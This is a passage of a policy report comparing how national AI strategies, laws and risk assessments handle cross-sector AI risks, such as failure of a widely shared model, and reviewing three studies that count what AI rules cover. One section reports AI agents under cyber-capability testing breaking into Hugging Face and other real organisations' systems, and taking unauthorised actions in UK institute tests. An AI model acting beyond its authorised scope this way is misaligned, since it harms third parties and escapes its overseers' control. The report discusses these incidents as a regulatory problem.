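When the centre published the 2025 assessment, it already had the task of looking at risks across sectors, but it lacked a matching legal mandate and some of the powers it might need. In the foreword, the justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, wrote that a planned law would put the centre on a statutory footing and update the rules for supervision and enforcement.

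In its 2025 edition, Switzerland tried for the first time to trace connections between hazards systematically. BABS asked the lead office for each hazard what could trigger or worsen it, and what other events it might cause. Staff then compared and merged the answers. In the resulting chart, storms, floods, earthquakes and armed conflict set off many other hazards, often by cutting electricity or mobile networks. A power cut can then make the original emergency harder to manage.

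This is close to having someone read and compare all the owners' reports, which the British system seems to lack. It is limited by its starting list, because the offices described links between 44 known hazards and a shared AI model is not one of them.

BABS left what it calls cumulative relationships off the chart because there are too many combinations, and too much uncertainty about them, to show in a fixed diagram. These relationships include a single cause that sets off several hazards at once, and unrelated events that coincide. A shared AI model would produce the first of these patterns.

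The office does mention AI in its outlook on long-term trends. It writes that combining AI, robotics and biotechnology brings opportunities and considerable risks, and that automating the control of critical infrastructure can make it more resilient while raising the risk of systemic failures or targeted cyber attacks. Its example is an enemy attack on connected electricity grids, and the British register's example of harm also involves an enemy. Elsewhere the office notes that AI is changing the nature of armed conflict.

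AI could enter the next edition of the Swiss risk assessment, due around 2030. The government has told the responsible offices to review the resilience of all 27 critical sectors using the same scoring method, and one of these reviews led to the gas shortage scenario. BABS also suggests that future work could study the main drivers of risk, dependence on other countries and combined scenarios. If the reviews showed that several sectors relied on the same AI model, that would be a good reason to write a scenario for it.

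### The European Union's promised assessment

A national government sees only its own country's dependence on a supplier, but the European Union could add up the exposure of 27 countries, many of which may rent the same models and cloud services. In the *Explanatory Memorandum to JOIN(2025)130* (2025), the text of its Preparedness Union Strategy, the European Commission promises an approach that covers all natural and human-made hazards and involves all levels of government. The European Union (2025) lists a "comprehensive risks and threats assessment" among the planned measures, along with a dashboard for crisis decision-makers and minimum preparedness standards. Officials planned the assessment for 2026.

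PreventionWeb's *Analysis of risks Europe is facing* describes a report on 47 risks, written to support the strategy and based on a review of scientific work and EU institutions' own reports. The report covers cross-border risks, new risks, and unlikely but very damaging events. AI failures could belong in any of these groups.

The Union's assessment will depend on what its members are willing to share. If each country reports its dependence on AI by sector, the Commission would have to identify the common suppliers itself. If countries report only the hazards on their national lists, the Union's assessment will have the same gaps as those lists. Since 2010 the Union has asked for national assessments that give an overview across sectors, but the Swiss example shows that a careful overview of known hazards can still miss a shared cause.

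### What the published documents can tell an outsider

Some of the differences between these countries come from the purpose of each document. The Irish overview is meant to help ministers think about long-term change, so it can include a broad entry such as AI. The Swiss assessment helps fire services, hospitals and cantons prepare for disasters, so it needs a specific event. The difference does not prove that one government worries about AI more than the other. Switzerland, for example, leaves out espionage because it chose to cover it in other reports.

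Agreement between governments is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they borrow each other's methods. BABS says that its procedure follows those of Britain and the Netherlands, and that it adapted its method for judging deliberate attacks partly from Britain and Singapore. Australian researchers have used the British method to study AI risks. If several countries lack a scenario for a shared AI failure, each may have considered the hazard and set it aside, or their shared methods may have led them all to miss it.

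As in Britain, classified plans may differ from the published documents, which also limits wider comparisons. For *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report prepared for the World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led a team that assessed how ready 24 countries were to manage the risks of the most capable AI. The team used public information up to the end of August 2026 and scored six areas with 22 indicators.

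They found that most countries had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, or for data governance and the security of AI supply chains. This fits the Irish and Dutch cases, where public bodies are studying AI but shared failures remain hard to place. The team warns against treating its results as a ranking. Because it counted only arrangements that outsiders can verify, it may have missed some that governments keep private.

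Scored scenarios give better evidence of preparation, because outsiders can compare scores between editions. BABS lowered its estimate of the damage from a long electricity shortage between 2020 and 2025, and attributed the change to measures including a reserve power station, a pool of emergency generators and limits on large consumers' use of power. It also lowered its estimate for a mobile network failure, partly because emergency meeting points, where people can go for help when phones fail, had become widespread. The Swiss assessment has no such baseline for AI, so nobody can use it to tell whether the country is becoming more or less able to cope with losing a model.

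## How AI strategies divide the work between sector regulators and central bodies

Governments also divide responsibility for AI through their AI strategies and laws, which apply in ordinary times as well as in emergencies. Most follow one of two designs. In a sector-led design, existing regulators apply common principles to AI in their own fields while a small central team watches for gaps. In a horizontal design, a single law covers AI in every industry and places duties on model developers.

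Rich countries are split on whether to pass a broad AI law. Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, compared the 38 OECD members in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). Countries and US states with a broad AI law accounted for about 35% of the members' combined GDP, and those with no AI law for 49%. The rest had narrow laws.

### Existing regulators and a small central team

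The British version began with *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper in which UK ministers chose not to propose a general AI law. Instead they gave regulators five principles to interpret in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. After consulting on the plan, the government still wanted to avoid "unnecessary blanket rules", according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to AI White Paper*. Most of the work fell to the regulators for competition, data protection, communications and financial conduct, according to the law firm Ashurst's guide *United Kingdom* (2025).

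The principles have no legal force of their own, so a regulator can apply them only within its existing powers, which rarely cover the company that developed the model.

According to JD Supra's *The UK's approach to AI*, UK ministers acknowledged that some AI risks would fall outside every existing regulator's remit, which left room for closer cooperation, wider remits or new legislation. They also set up a central team to "continuously examine cross-cutting AI risks". Respondents to the consultation widely welcomed a central function because they feared overlaps, gaps and poor coordination without one, according to Haynes Boone's *Publication of UK Government's response to 2023 White Paper on AI regulation*. The team kept the unpublished AI risk register and had to persuade others to act.

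In its consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government examined the case for new duties on developers of highly capable general-purpose systems. It had not legislated for these duties by March 2025, when Ashurst's lawyers described the mood under the new Labour government as favouring light-touch legislation.

Australia came to the same design after first trying to set rules across sectors. In September 2024 its government proposed mandatory "guardrails" on testing, risk management and transparency for high-risk AI, which would have included every general-purpose model above a technical threshold. The government dropped that approach in its National AI Plan of December 2025. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, says that agencies and regulators "retain responsibility for identifying, assessing, and addressing potential AI-related harms"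 in their own domains.

The central body in the Australian plan is a new AI Safety Institute, with A$29.9 million in funding according to SBS News' *Government announces long-awaited national plan for artificial intelligence*. The institute studies both what models can do and the harm people suffer when others use them. Existing regulators are to "report any gaps in laws" to it. One organisation will therefore receive reports from every sector, but those reports may not reveal that several sectors depend on the same model. A banking regulator whose laws work well has no gap to report, even if every hospital uses the same model as its banks.

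The Australian government also leaves open who would manage a large AI emergency. It says its general crisis framework will apply and that it "will consider" how to manage AI harms under that framework so that roles and responsibilities stay clear.

Canada fits the design more loosely. Its first attempt at a comprehensive AI law lapsed in January 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy*, and ministers have not revived it. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the government published in June 2026, promises new privacy and online safety laws and C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to track emerging risks and evaluate models. Its safety chapter has no common principles for regulators like the British five.

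The law professor Michael Geist argues that this leaves too much uncovered. In *AI for All, Details to Follow* (2026), he accepts the decision not to copy the European law but writes that more money for the institute can't by itself deal with automated decisions in hiring or police use of AI.

### Duties on the developer

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the main example of a horizontal law. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models. Every developer that sells such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation and give companies that build on the model the information they need, though the requirements are looser for openly published models.

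Developers have further duties if their model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes this when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). These developers must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models in any of the places it studied outside the EU.

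The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

The Act keeps sector regulators in place, and national authorities still supervise the products that companies build with AI, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. The AI Office deals directly with the AI's developer on behalf of all 27 countries, a task that nobody on the British list of lead departments has.

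South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, takes the same approach with lighter penalties. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The largest fine is 30 million won, roughly US$20,000, which is too small to matter much to a company that can afford to train such a system. The law's main effect may be to give one ministry the developers' risk assessments.

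### How the two designs treat a shared model

The European law comes closest to covering correlated failure, but its definition of systemic risk creates a difficulty. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and able to spread widely among the companies and people who use the model. The preamble lists "disruptions of critical sectors" as an example of such a risk.

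A faulty update that made a popular model misread figures would do a lot of damage because so many organisations use the model. But misreading figures is not an advanced capability, so a developer could argue that the risk was outside the definition. The AI Office could reply that organisations adopted the model so widely because of its capabilities. Nobody has yet tested either reading in court.

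In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) call the definition of systemic risk too narrow because it ties such risk to the most advanced models, although ordinary ones can also cause mass discrimination or widespread false answers. A smaller model built deep into critical infrastructure could escape the extra duties, while an enormous model that few people use would have to meet them. They contrast this with finance, where regulators have long looked at how institutions affect one another as well as the condition of each one.

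Hacker and colleagues also distinguish the failure of one widely used model from the failure of several models at once. Models from different companies can share weaknesses because they have similar training data or designs. A developer can't assess this danger alone, since it knows only its own model. The AI Office could compare the assessments it receives from every developer, but the Act puts the duty to assess on each developer separately.

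The Commission's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, names four systemic risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include faults shared by many users, although developers must also look for other risks.

The compute threshold has one advantage in that everyone can apply it before a model goes on sale, when nobody yet knows how many hospitals will rely on the model. The Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission consider how many business users a model has when deciding whether to add it to the list, but Hacker and colleagues object that this test also remains tied to the most advanced models.

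The horizontal design does less to address dependence on providers. The chapter on general-purpose models does not oblige developers to keep a model available or to warn customers before withdrawing it. If the Commission used its power to restrict a model, it could cause the sudden loss that dependent organisations fear. Before doing so, officials would need to find out from the developer or national regulators who relies on the model.

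Canada's government deals with dependence most directly. *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), which announced the strategy, warns that slow adoption could leave "critical parts of our AI ecosystem under foreign control". The strategy itself calls the country's reliance on foreign infrastructure "a strategic exposure". Ministers want computing under Canadian control so that no foreign government can limit or end access to it. They plan to build a public supercomputer and support large data centres, and they promise to promote open-source AI, which organisations can run on computers they choose.

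These measures would help if a foreign government cut off access, but would do less if a Canadian cloud company failed after most of the country had moved to it. Geist adds that a foreign court could still order a provider with operations abroad to hand over Canadian data, and calls domestic infrastructure without strong privacy law "sovereignty theatre". The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%, so if the strategy succeeds, the number of organisations a failure could affect will grow quickly.

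Australia's critical infrastructure rules cover some suppliers. They cover AI infrastructure only if it serves the government or other critical infrastructure, according to *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) in The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank.

The table sets out the nearest provision in each place. A dash marks an open question.

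| Place | Who looks across sectors | Correlated failure | Provider dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | A central government team | The team examines "cross-cutting AI risks" | The competition authority has reviewed the market for general-purpose models |
| Australia | The AI Safety Institute | Regulators report gaps in their laws | Infrastructure rules cover some suppliers |
| Canada | The AI Safety Institute tracks emerging risks | – | Investment in computing under Canadian control |
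| EU | The AI Office | Developers of the most advanced models assess systemic risks | No duty to keep a model available |
| South Korea | The science ministry | Developers of the largest systems assess their risks | – |

### The case for finding the gaps first

The Productivity Commission makes the fullest case for the sector-led design. It reasons that AI mostly makes existing harms easier to cause or more common. Fraud, discrimination and unsafe medical devices were already illegal, and the bodies that enforce those laws know their industries. The Commission wants each regulator to carry out a "gap analysis" before the government considers any law specific to AI.

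In such a review, an agency asks how people use AI in its field and whether this adds a risk of serious harm compared with not using AI. It then works out who could prevent the harm, and whether current law would cover it with better guidance or enforcement. If not, the government should first amend existing law in a way that applies to any technology, and pass a law specific to AI only as a last resort.

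The Commission's example is fake sexual imagery, which AI has made cheap to produce. In 2024 the Australian Parliament made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether real or fake. The offence doesn't depend on how the image was made, so it will still apply when the software changes.

In the medicines regulator's review, staff concluded that the law on medical devices was largely suitable for AI, but that terms such as "manufacturer" might need new definitions. The Treasury found a similar problem with "manufacturer" in consumer law. An official drafting one AI law for the whole economy would be less likely to spot such details than a specialist in the field.

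The Commission's other main worry is duplication. Medical device rules already require testing and risk management much like the proposed guardrails, so a second set would add cost without making patients safer. The Commission also cites studies linking the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to a 24% fall in investment in technology start-ups and a halving of the number of new apps. These figures show that a broad technology law can be expensive, but they are weaker evidence about AI rules because the GDPR governs personal data and, as the Commission notes, most of the studies cover only the short term.

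*Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023), a paper by British academics, argued that a sector-led approach using existing regulators could support new forms of oversight suited to each context, but expressed unease about the government's growing emphasis on promoting innovation.

The Commission received more than 700 submissions on its interim report, which covered data policy as well as AI. Business groups generally supported delaying mandatory rules until the reviews were complete. The Human Technology Institute, a research centre, wanted a fast, high-level gap analysis to run alongside work on the guardrails. The Commission replied that officials would then be designing a law without knowing which gaps it had to fill. Critics countered in The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* that delay could expose people to significant harm.

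A more serious difficulty is that a gap analysis will miss the risks of general-purpose models if nobody has been asked to look for them. Replying to the interim report in September 2025, The Strategist accepted that the medicines regulator should deal with AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator with AI in aircraft, but argued that "no one is responsible" for understanding and addressing the risks of general-purpose AI itself.

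The Commission's final report repeats a list of AI risks from the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by an international panel of experts. The list includes "single points of failure". But the Commission recommends that each review consider the added risk from AI "in a specific use-case", and that the agency with expertise in that use carry out the review. One model's failure across many industries has no single use case, so no agency's review has to cover it.

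By December 2025 the health department, the medicines regulator and the Treasury had finished reviews. The medicines regulator's legislative review, which the Commission recommends as a template, examined one piece of legislation and did not focus on broader policy. The central bank and the banking supervisor were monitoring AI but had not announced public reviews.

The Commission's partial answer is that agencies should work closely with the AI Safety Institute to keep the whole effort consistent. The institute, which the government announced after The Strategist's article, could take on the missing task. It would need to ask every regulator which models the organisations they oversee rely on, and what would happen if one of those models failed. The National AI Plan gives the institute the job of monitoring, testing and sharing information, which would allow such an inquiry but doesn't require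 one.

The Commission is right that a law written before anyone has looked for gaps may duplicate rules that work. But hazards that cross sectors still need their own gap analysis, with a named body in charge, and the EU's law shows that passing a horizontal law first does not guarantee that anyone will conduct the analysis.

### The AI agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their models had also entered real organisations' systems during tests.

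According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people in ten of its own test runs. The public body best able to explain such incidents to ministers was therefore responsible for some of them. The institute published an account, but it is not a regulator and can't penalise a developer.

California acted through the courts, suing OpenAI on 16 November and alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The state also has a law on the most advanced models, SB 53, which attaches duties to "critical safety incidents". But the allegation of foreseeable harm resembles an ordinary negligence claim, which a court can hear without a special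 AI law. This supports the Productivity Commission's view that old laws can reach new technology. However, the suit came four months after the attack, and a court case about one company's conduct doesn't make anyone responsible for supervising how other companies run their tests.

The European Commission had an office whose job included questioning AI companies, and by mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report on 4 December, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

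Some lawyers argue that the tests are beyond the Commission's reach because the AI Act does not apply to "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on sale. But the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The companies could answer that they meant to run a simulation, and that the Act uses the phrase for trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory. The Commission could reply that an agent attacking a real company is in the real world, whatever the developer intended. The exemption is also harder to claim for a model that was already on sale when the company tested it.

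If the lawyers are right, the horizontal law doesn't cover the most capable models when they are first switched on. Lawmakers had a good reason for the exemption, since they didn't want to burden laboratories that never release their work. But the exemption assumes that testing a model is safer than selling it, which the July incidents contradict.

A sector-led system would have had more trouble finding a regulator to respond. A data protection regulator could step in if the agents had exposed personal records, and a financial regulator if they had disrupted a bank, but an attack on a platform for AI developers doesn't obviously belong to any industry's regulator. Criminal law is also an awkward fit. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence when a person intends it, and in these cases no person did. The Productivity Commission lists this as one of its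 four types of gap, in which an act would clearly break the law if a person did it but its status is unclear when AI does.

### The weaknesses in widely used cryptography

The second case began with a hazard that crosses sectors even more completely. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Banks, hospitals, government departments and shops depend on cryptography to keep messages secret and to check who sent them. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government beforehand.

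The National Security Agency, the US intelligence agency that protects the government's most sensitive networks, had already urged their operators on 2 December to "immediately accelerate" the move to newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The discovery doesn't affect those standards. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, 2026) reports that the United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use.

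Nobody had to decide which ministry was responsible, because these agencies already dealt with weak cryptography. Their duties are the same whether a mathematician, a foreign intelligence service or an AI model finds the weakness. Governments had also chosen the remedy years earlier, because they expected quantum computers to break some of the same algorithms eventually. This is the strongest evidence for the view that existing bodies can cope with AI hazards, and a horizontal AI law seems to have added little. The models were unreleased, so the research exemption might have put them outside the EU's law anyway.

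The case is also unusually favourable. The companies chose to go to the government first, and a public body was already responsible for protecting what AI put at risk. No public body has an equivalent responsibility for a model that thousands of organisations share. Even for cryptography, the agencies' reach is uneven. Britain's agency can advise a bank to change its systems but can't order it to, so how fast each industry switches will depend on its companies and their regulators.

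## Studies that count which AI risks the rules cover

In 2026, three research teams sorted governments' AI laws, guidelines and plans by the risks they cover and the bodies they put in charge. Reading hundreds of documents this way can reveal a hazard that none of them covers, which is hard to notice from one country's documents alone.

Schwab and colleagues split 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills into 382 provisions, each a single requirement, recommendation or ban. The documents came from twenty jurisdictions, including the UK, Canada, South Korea and the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. The team looked for duties to assess risks to whole sectors or societies, rules on testing models, prohibitions, and duties to report serious incidents.

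*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) measures how often U.S. federal documents mention each of 24 AI risks and 14 sectors of the economy, and compares the results with experts' opinions on which sectors are most vulnerable.

Qiao and colleagues looked for working arrangements as well as rules. They broke their 22 indicators into 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether officials have held an emergency exercise with an AI scenario. The answers determined which of five grades each indicator received, and the top two meant a country had "relatively stable arrangements". Adopting a rule did not count as carrying it out, so the study required a public record of action since January 2024 for questions about practice.

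| | Schwab and colleagues | Hung and colleagues | Qiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 20 jurisdictions, including the EU | US federal government | 24 countries |
| Material | 101 documents | 684 documents | Public evidence on 130 questions |
| Cut-off | 30 July 2026 | 20 January 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
| Who did the coding | Claude Opus proposed most entries and researchers checked them | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Researchers, using tools to organise the material |

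### How much of the coding AI did

Hung and colleagues took their data from an MIT project that had used Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score each document from 1 to 3 on each risk and sector. A score of 1 meant no mention, 2 meant a brief mention, and 3 meant the document described specific measures, usually in a paragraph or more. This produced about 26,000 scores for the 684 documents. The project chose Claude after comparing several models with human experts on only six documents, a small test for that many scores. Hung and colleagues call for more extensive validation.

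Schwab and colleagues relied on AI almost as much but checked it more closely. Claude Opus helped extract 471 of their 587 records, which include 205 findings that a jurisdiction has no rule of a certain kind. A researcher then compared every entry with the original text. This check catches wrong entries more easily than provisions the model overlooked, so the team also asked outside experts to review the results for each jurisdiction. The researchers depended on machine translation for documents in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean.

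### Who must assess a risk, and who hears the result

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision on assessing systemic risk. This count overstates how common the practice is, because it includes Chile and Nigeria, which have only unpassed bills. Only four jurisdictions have any such duty in binding law. It applies to companies that develop models in the EU and South Korea, to courts and distributors of synthetic campaign material in Brazil, and to suppliers of internet services in Australia. Across all four subjects, 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are binding.

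Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions require the assessor to give the results to a named authority. This somewhat overstates the problem, since the assessor is itself a public authority in 46% of the provisions. But where the assessor is a company, it could find that its model fails in a way that would affect hospitals and banks at the same time, and have no duty to tell anyone who could warn them.

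The UK has about a third of the provisions that make a public authority the assessor. Many provisions in this group concern risk registers, coordination centres and plans for future monitoring. A commitment to keep an AI risk register, like the one DSIT made, can therefore add to a country's total even if the government never publishes the register.

### What South Korea requires of developers

Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but in the body of the paper they count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as such a requirement.

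The abstract seems to be right on this point. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's English version of the Act (2026), Article 30 is headed "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", which suggests that the government helps companies that want certification but does not require it. Article 32, by contrast, is headed "Obligation to ensure AI safety".

South Korea requires developers of the largest systems to manage risks and report the results to the science ministry. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a local representative to submit the results, and the minister can investigate suspected breaches, according to the law firm Shin & Kim.

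The duty covers few systems because, as Schwab and colleagues read the decree that accompanies the Act, a system must pass the computing threshold, be state of the art and meet a test of how severe its risks are. Of the risks they coded in the Act, the most specific are to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. A failure that struck hospitals and banks together would fit this list better than it fits the compulsory risks in the EU's code of practice, such as cyber attacks and loss of control.

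### Institutes that test models but have no powers

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI models. Schwab and colleagues found that only one of these bodies, the EU's AI Office, has the power to act on what it finds. The institutes in countries such as Canada, India, Japan and Singapore can only publish or advise. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

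Rules on testing are also weak. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, only six are binding, and 90 let or require organisations to assess themselves. Most provisions name a kind of test without saying what a model must do to pass.

A country whose AI safety institute has no enforcement powers may still have them elsewhere in government. South Korea's AI Safety Institute can't penalise a developer, but the minister can open an investigation. An expert told the researchers that companies in Japan take guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". Keeping testing separate from punishment may help, since a company may show more of its work to a body that can't fine it.

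The separation causes more trouble when many industries use the same model. If Britain's institute found a fault in such a model, it would have to persuade the developer to fix it or, if that failed, take its evidence to each industry's regulator in turn.

Governments have mostly given AI work to bodies they already had. Of the 144 public bodies that Schwab and colleagues recorded, 113 existed before they took on AI work. Governments created the other 31 for AI, and only four of those have enforcement powers, including one that is still just a proposal in a Kenyan bill.

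An advantage of using existing regulators is that they already have authority that a new AI agency would need years to acquire. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, issued guidance on AI that is not formally law, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. However, the central bank's influence extends only to the firms it licenses.

### Which risks the documents mention

Hung and colleagues measured coverage in two ways. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk, and depth is the share of those mentions that get the top score for detail. For example, 332 documents mention security weaknesses in AI systems, a breadth of 49%. Of these, 73 describe measures in detail, a depth of 22%. No risk has a depth above 50%.

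Only nine documents, or 1.3% of the total, mention risks from AI systems interacting with one another, such as conflict, collusion and failures that cascade from one system to the next. One of the nine covers these risks in detail. The expert panel nevertheless judged several sectors highly vulnerable to them. Hung and colleagues suggest that officials write little about them because the risks are new and technical, and because the law has barely settled who is accountable when one company's AI agent harms another's.

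The category is the study's closest match to correlated failure, but users of a shared model can fail together even if their systems don't interact. None of the 24 risks describes this kind of failure, although one covers unreliable systems and another covers the concentration of power in a few companies. The study therefore can't show whether US officials have overlooked it.

Schwab and colleagues provide better evidence on provider dependence because their definition of systemic risk included it. Reliance on a few suppliers of models or computing counted if it could seriously damage a sector and a named body had to keep it under review. Only five provisions name concentration of power as a risk, compared with 21 each for cyber risks and fundamental rights.

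Only two provisions involve monitoring the market itself. Both come from the 2024 review of general-purpose models by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which committed to tracking partnerships between companies in that market. This could help officials understand which companies depend on which others.

### Comparing attention with vulnerability

Hung and colleagues also wanted to know whether documents concentrate on the sectors most at risk. They used ratings from a panel of 272 experts, who scored each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 ("not at all vulnerable") to 5 ("extremely vulnerable"). They then calculated a number called the attention divergence:

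attention divergence = (vulnerability − 1) ÷ 4 − sector share

The first part converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 1. The sector share is the proportion of documents mentioning a risk that also mention the sector. Suppose experts rate a sector's vulnerability to a risk at 4, and 20 of the 100 documents that mention the risk also mention the sector. The rating becomes (4 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75 and the sector share is 0.20, so the attention divergence is 0.55. A positive number means that the sector gets less attention than its rating would suggest, and a negative number means that it gets more.

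For fraud, for example, experts gave finance the maximum rating of 5, which converts to 1.00, but only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the divergence is 0.80. This figure needs some caution because an appendix to the paper swaps the definitions of fraud and cyber attacks, probably through a copying error.

The two halves of the formula measure different things, and a gap of zero isn't a sensible target. For finance to reach zero on fraud, every federal document that mentions AI fraud would have to mention finance, even documents about schools. The paper uses the scores only to rank sectors.

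Each sector's score is the square root of the average of its 24 squared divergences. Squaring gives extra weight to large gaps. With only two risks, gaps of 0.5 and 0.5 would give a score of 0.5, but gaps of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.64. Squaring also makes negative numbers positive, so a sector with far more coverage than its rating suggests can get a high score too. Finance has the highest score of any sector, and its coverage is clearly low for its rating. Its median rating is 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad group of risks mention it.

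A second version of the score accounts for detail. It replaces the sector share with the square root of the product of that share and an adjusted depth. The adjusted depth is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the proportion of relevant documents that cover the sector in detail. In the example above, if 30% of the 20 documents were detailed, the adjusted depth would be 0.37 and the gap would shrink from 0.55 to 0.48. If none were, the gap would grow to 0.61. Finance and health care have the largest gaps on this measure.

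Some of the scores are unstable because they are based on few documents. Only nine documents mention interacting AI systems, so one more such document about banking could raise finance's share for that risk by about ten percentage points.

### Laws the counts leave out

Finance is also one of the most heavily regulated industries, which makes its top place in the ranking hard to interpret. The study's archive covers documents that deal directly with AI and generally leaves out laws that apply to any technology. A rule that makes a bank answer for its customers' losses still applies when the bank uses AI, but it isn't counted. The scores therefore measure how much attention officials give to AI in each sector, and a sector with few documents about AI may still be well protected.

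The other two studies also leave out some general laws that can apply to AI. Schwab and colleagues found 12 binding provisions in the UK, all of them in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act. The Treasury's power to designate critical third parties isn't among them, though it could bring an AI supplier under financial supervision. Qiao and colleagues did not count general cyber security or data protection law. A government that followed the Australian Productivity Commission's advice and amended its existing laws without mentioning AI would look inactive in all three studies.

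The counts are also incomplete on national security. Schwab and colleagues excluded it because many of the documents are secret, and an outsider can't tell a secret rule from a missing one. Hung and colleagues included it and found it in 415 documents, more than any other sector, but they could not include classified documents. A count would miss much of the preparation that helped agencies respond to the weaknesses in cryptography.

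Some counts also overstate coverage because they give all documents equal weight. Hung and colleagues counted a bill that never became law the same as a statute, and a law on AI training for procurement staff the same as a major executive order. Schwab and colleagues recorded the legal force of each provision, so their finding of how few are binding is more informative than their total.

### Harm that shows only in the total

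The finding most relevant to a shared model is that every incident-reporting duty Schwab and colleagues found makes one organisation report on what it controls. A developer reports on its own model, and a company using a model reports on its own system. No duty requires anyone to combine reports from several developers or compare them across industries. A harm visible only when reports are combined "has no addressee anywhere in the sample", they write, because no body has the job of combining them.

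This is the three studies' most direct evidence of a mandate gap, though it covers only published, civilian rules that deal with general-purpose AI. A regulator could still compare reports without a duty to do so. One provision partly addresses this gap by directing a supervisor to build an overall view of the models its licensed firms use, but the firms' reports are voluntary and the view covers only one industry.

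Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no rule of their own on reporting serious AI incidents, although EU law covers two of them, France and Germany. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report such incidents. South Korea was consulting on a measure that might partly fill this gap.

Some governments send AI incidents through reporting systems they built for other purposes. This saves time, and companies already know the procedure. But these systems respond to the events they were designed for, such as a leak of personal data, a service outage or a suspicious payment. A model that kept running but gave wrong answers might cause none of these events.

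South Korea's voluntary guidelines for financial companies are an exception, because they tell firms to report an AI incident that might grow into a systemic risk, even before it has happened.

Qiao and colleagues found that few countries have stable arrangements for reporting incidents. This is partly independent confirmation of this weakness, since the two studies share 13 countries but use different methods. However, the grades Qiao and colleagues gave may make countries look better prepared for a shared failure than they are. A country can earn the second-highest grade for incident reporting if it has a reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a record of handling an incident, even if the body that receives the reports never passes them to another body. About 40% of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for emergency response, but a country could get the top grade in that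 area without any agreed way for its agencies to work together, if it had a plan, had dealt with and reviewed an incident, and could show that a system had recovered.

A register of AI systems in use could help officials notice that many services rely on one model, if the entries named the model. Qiao and colleagues assessed registration and auditing together and found them among the least developed areas in their study.

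The United States, which Schwab and colleagues did not cover, appears to have a similar gap. They cite research comparing California's SB 53 with the EU's AI Act, which found that neither law has a mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report. If a faulty model caused one minor error in each of a thousand organisations, they could all comply with the law and no authority would receive a report.

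## Audits and inquiries into how departments assess risk

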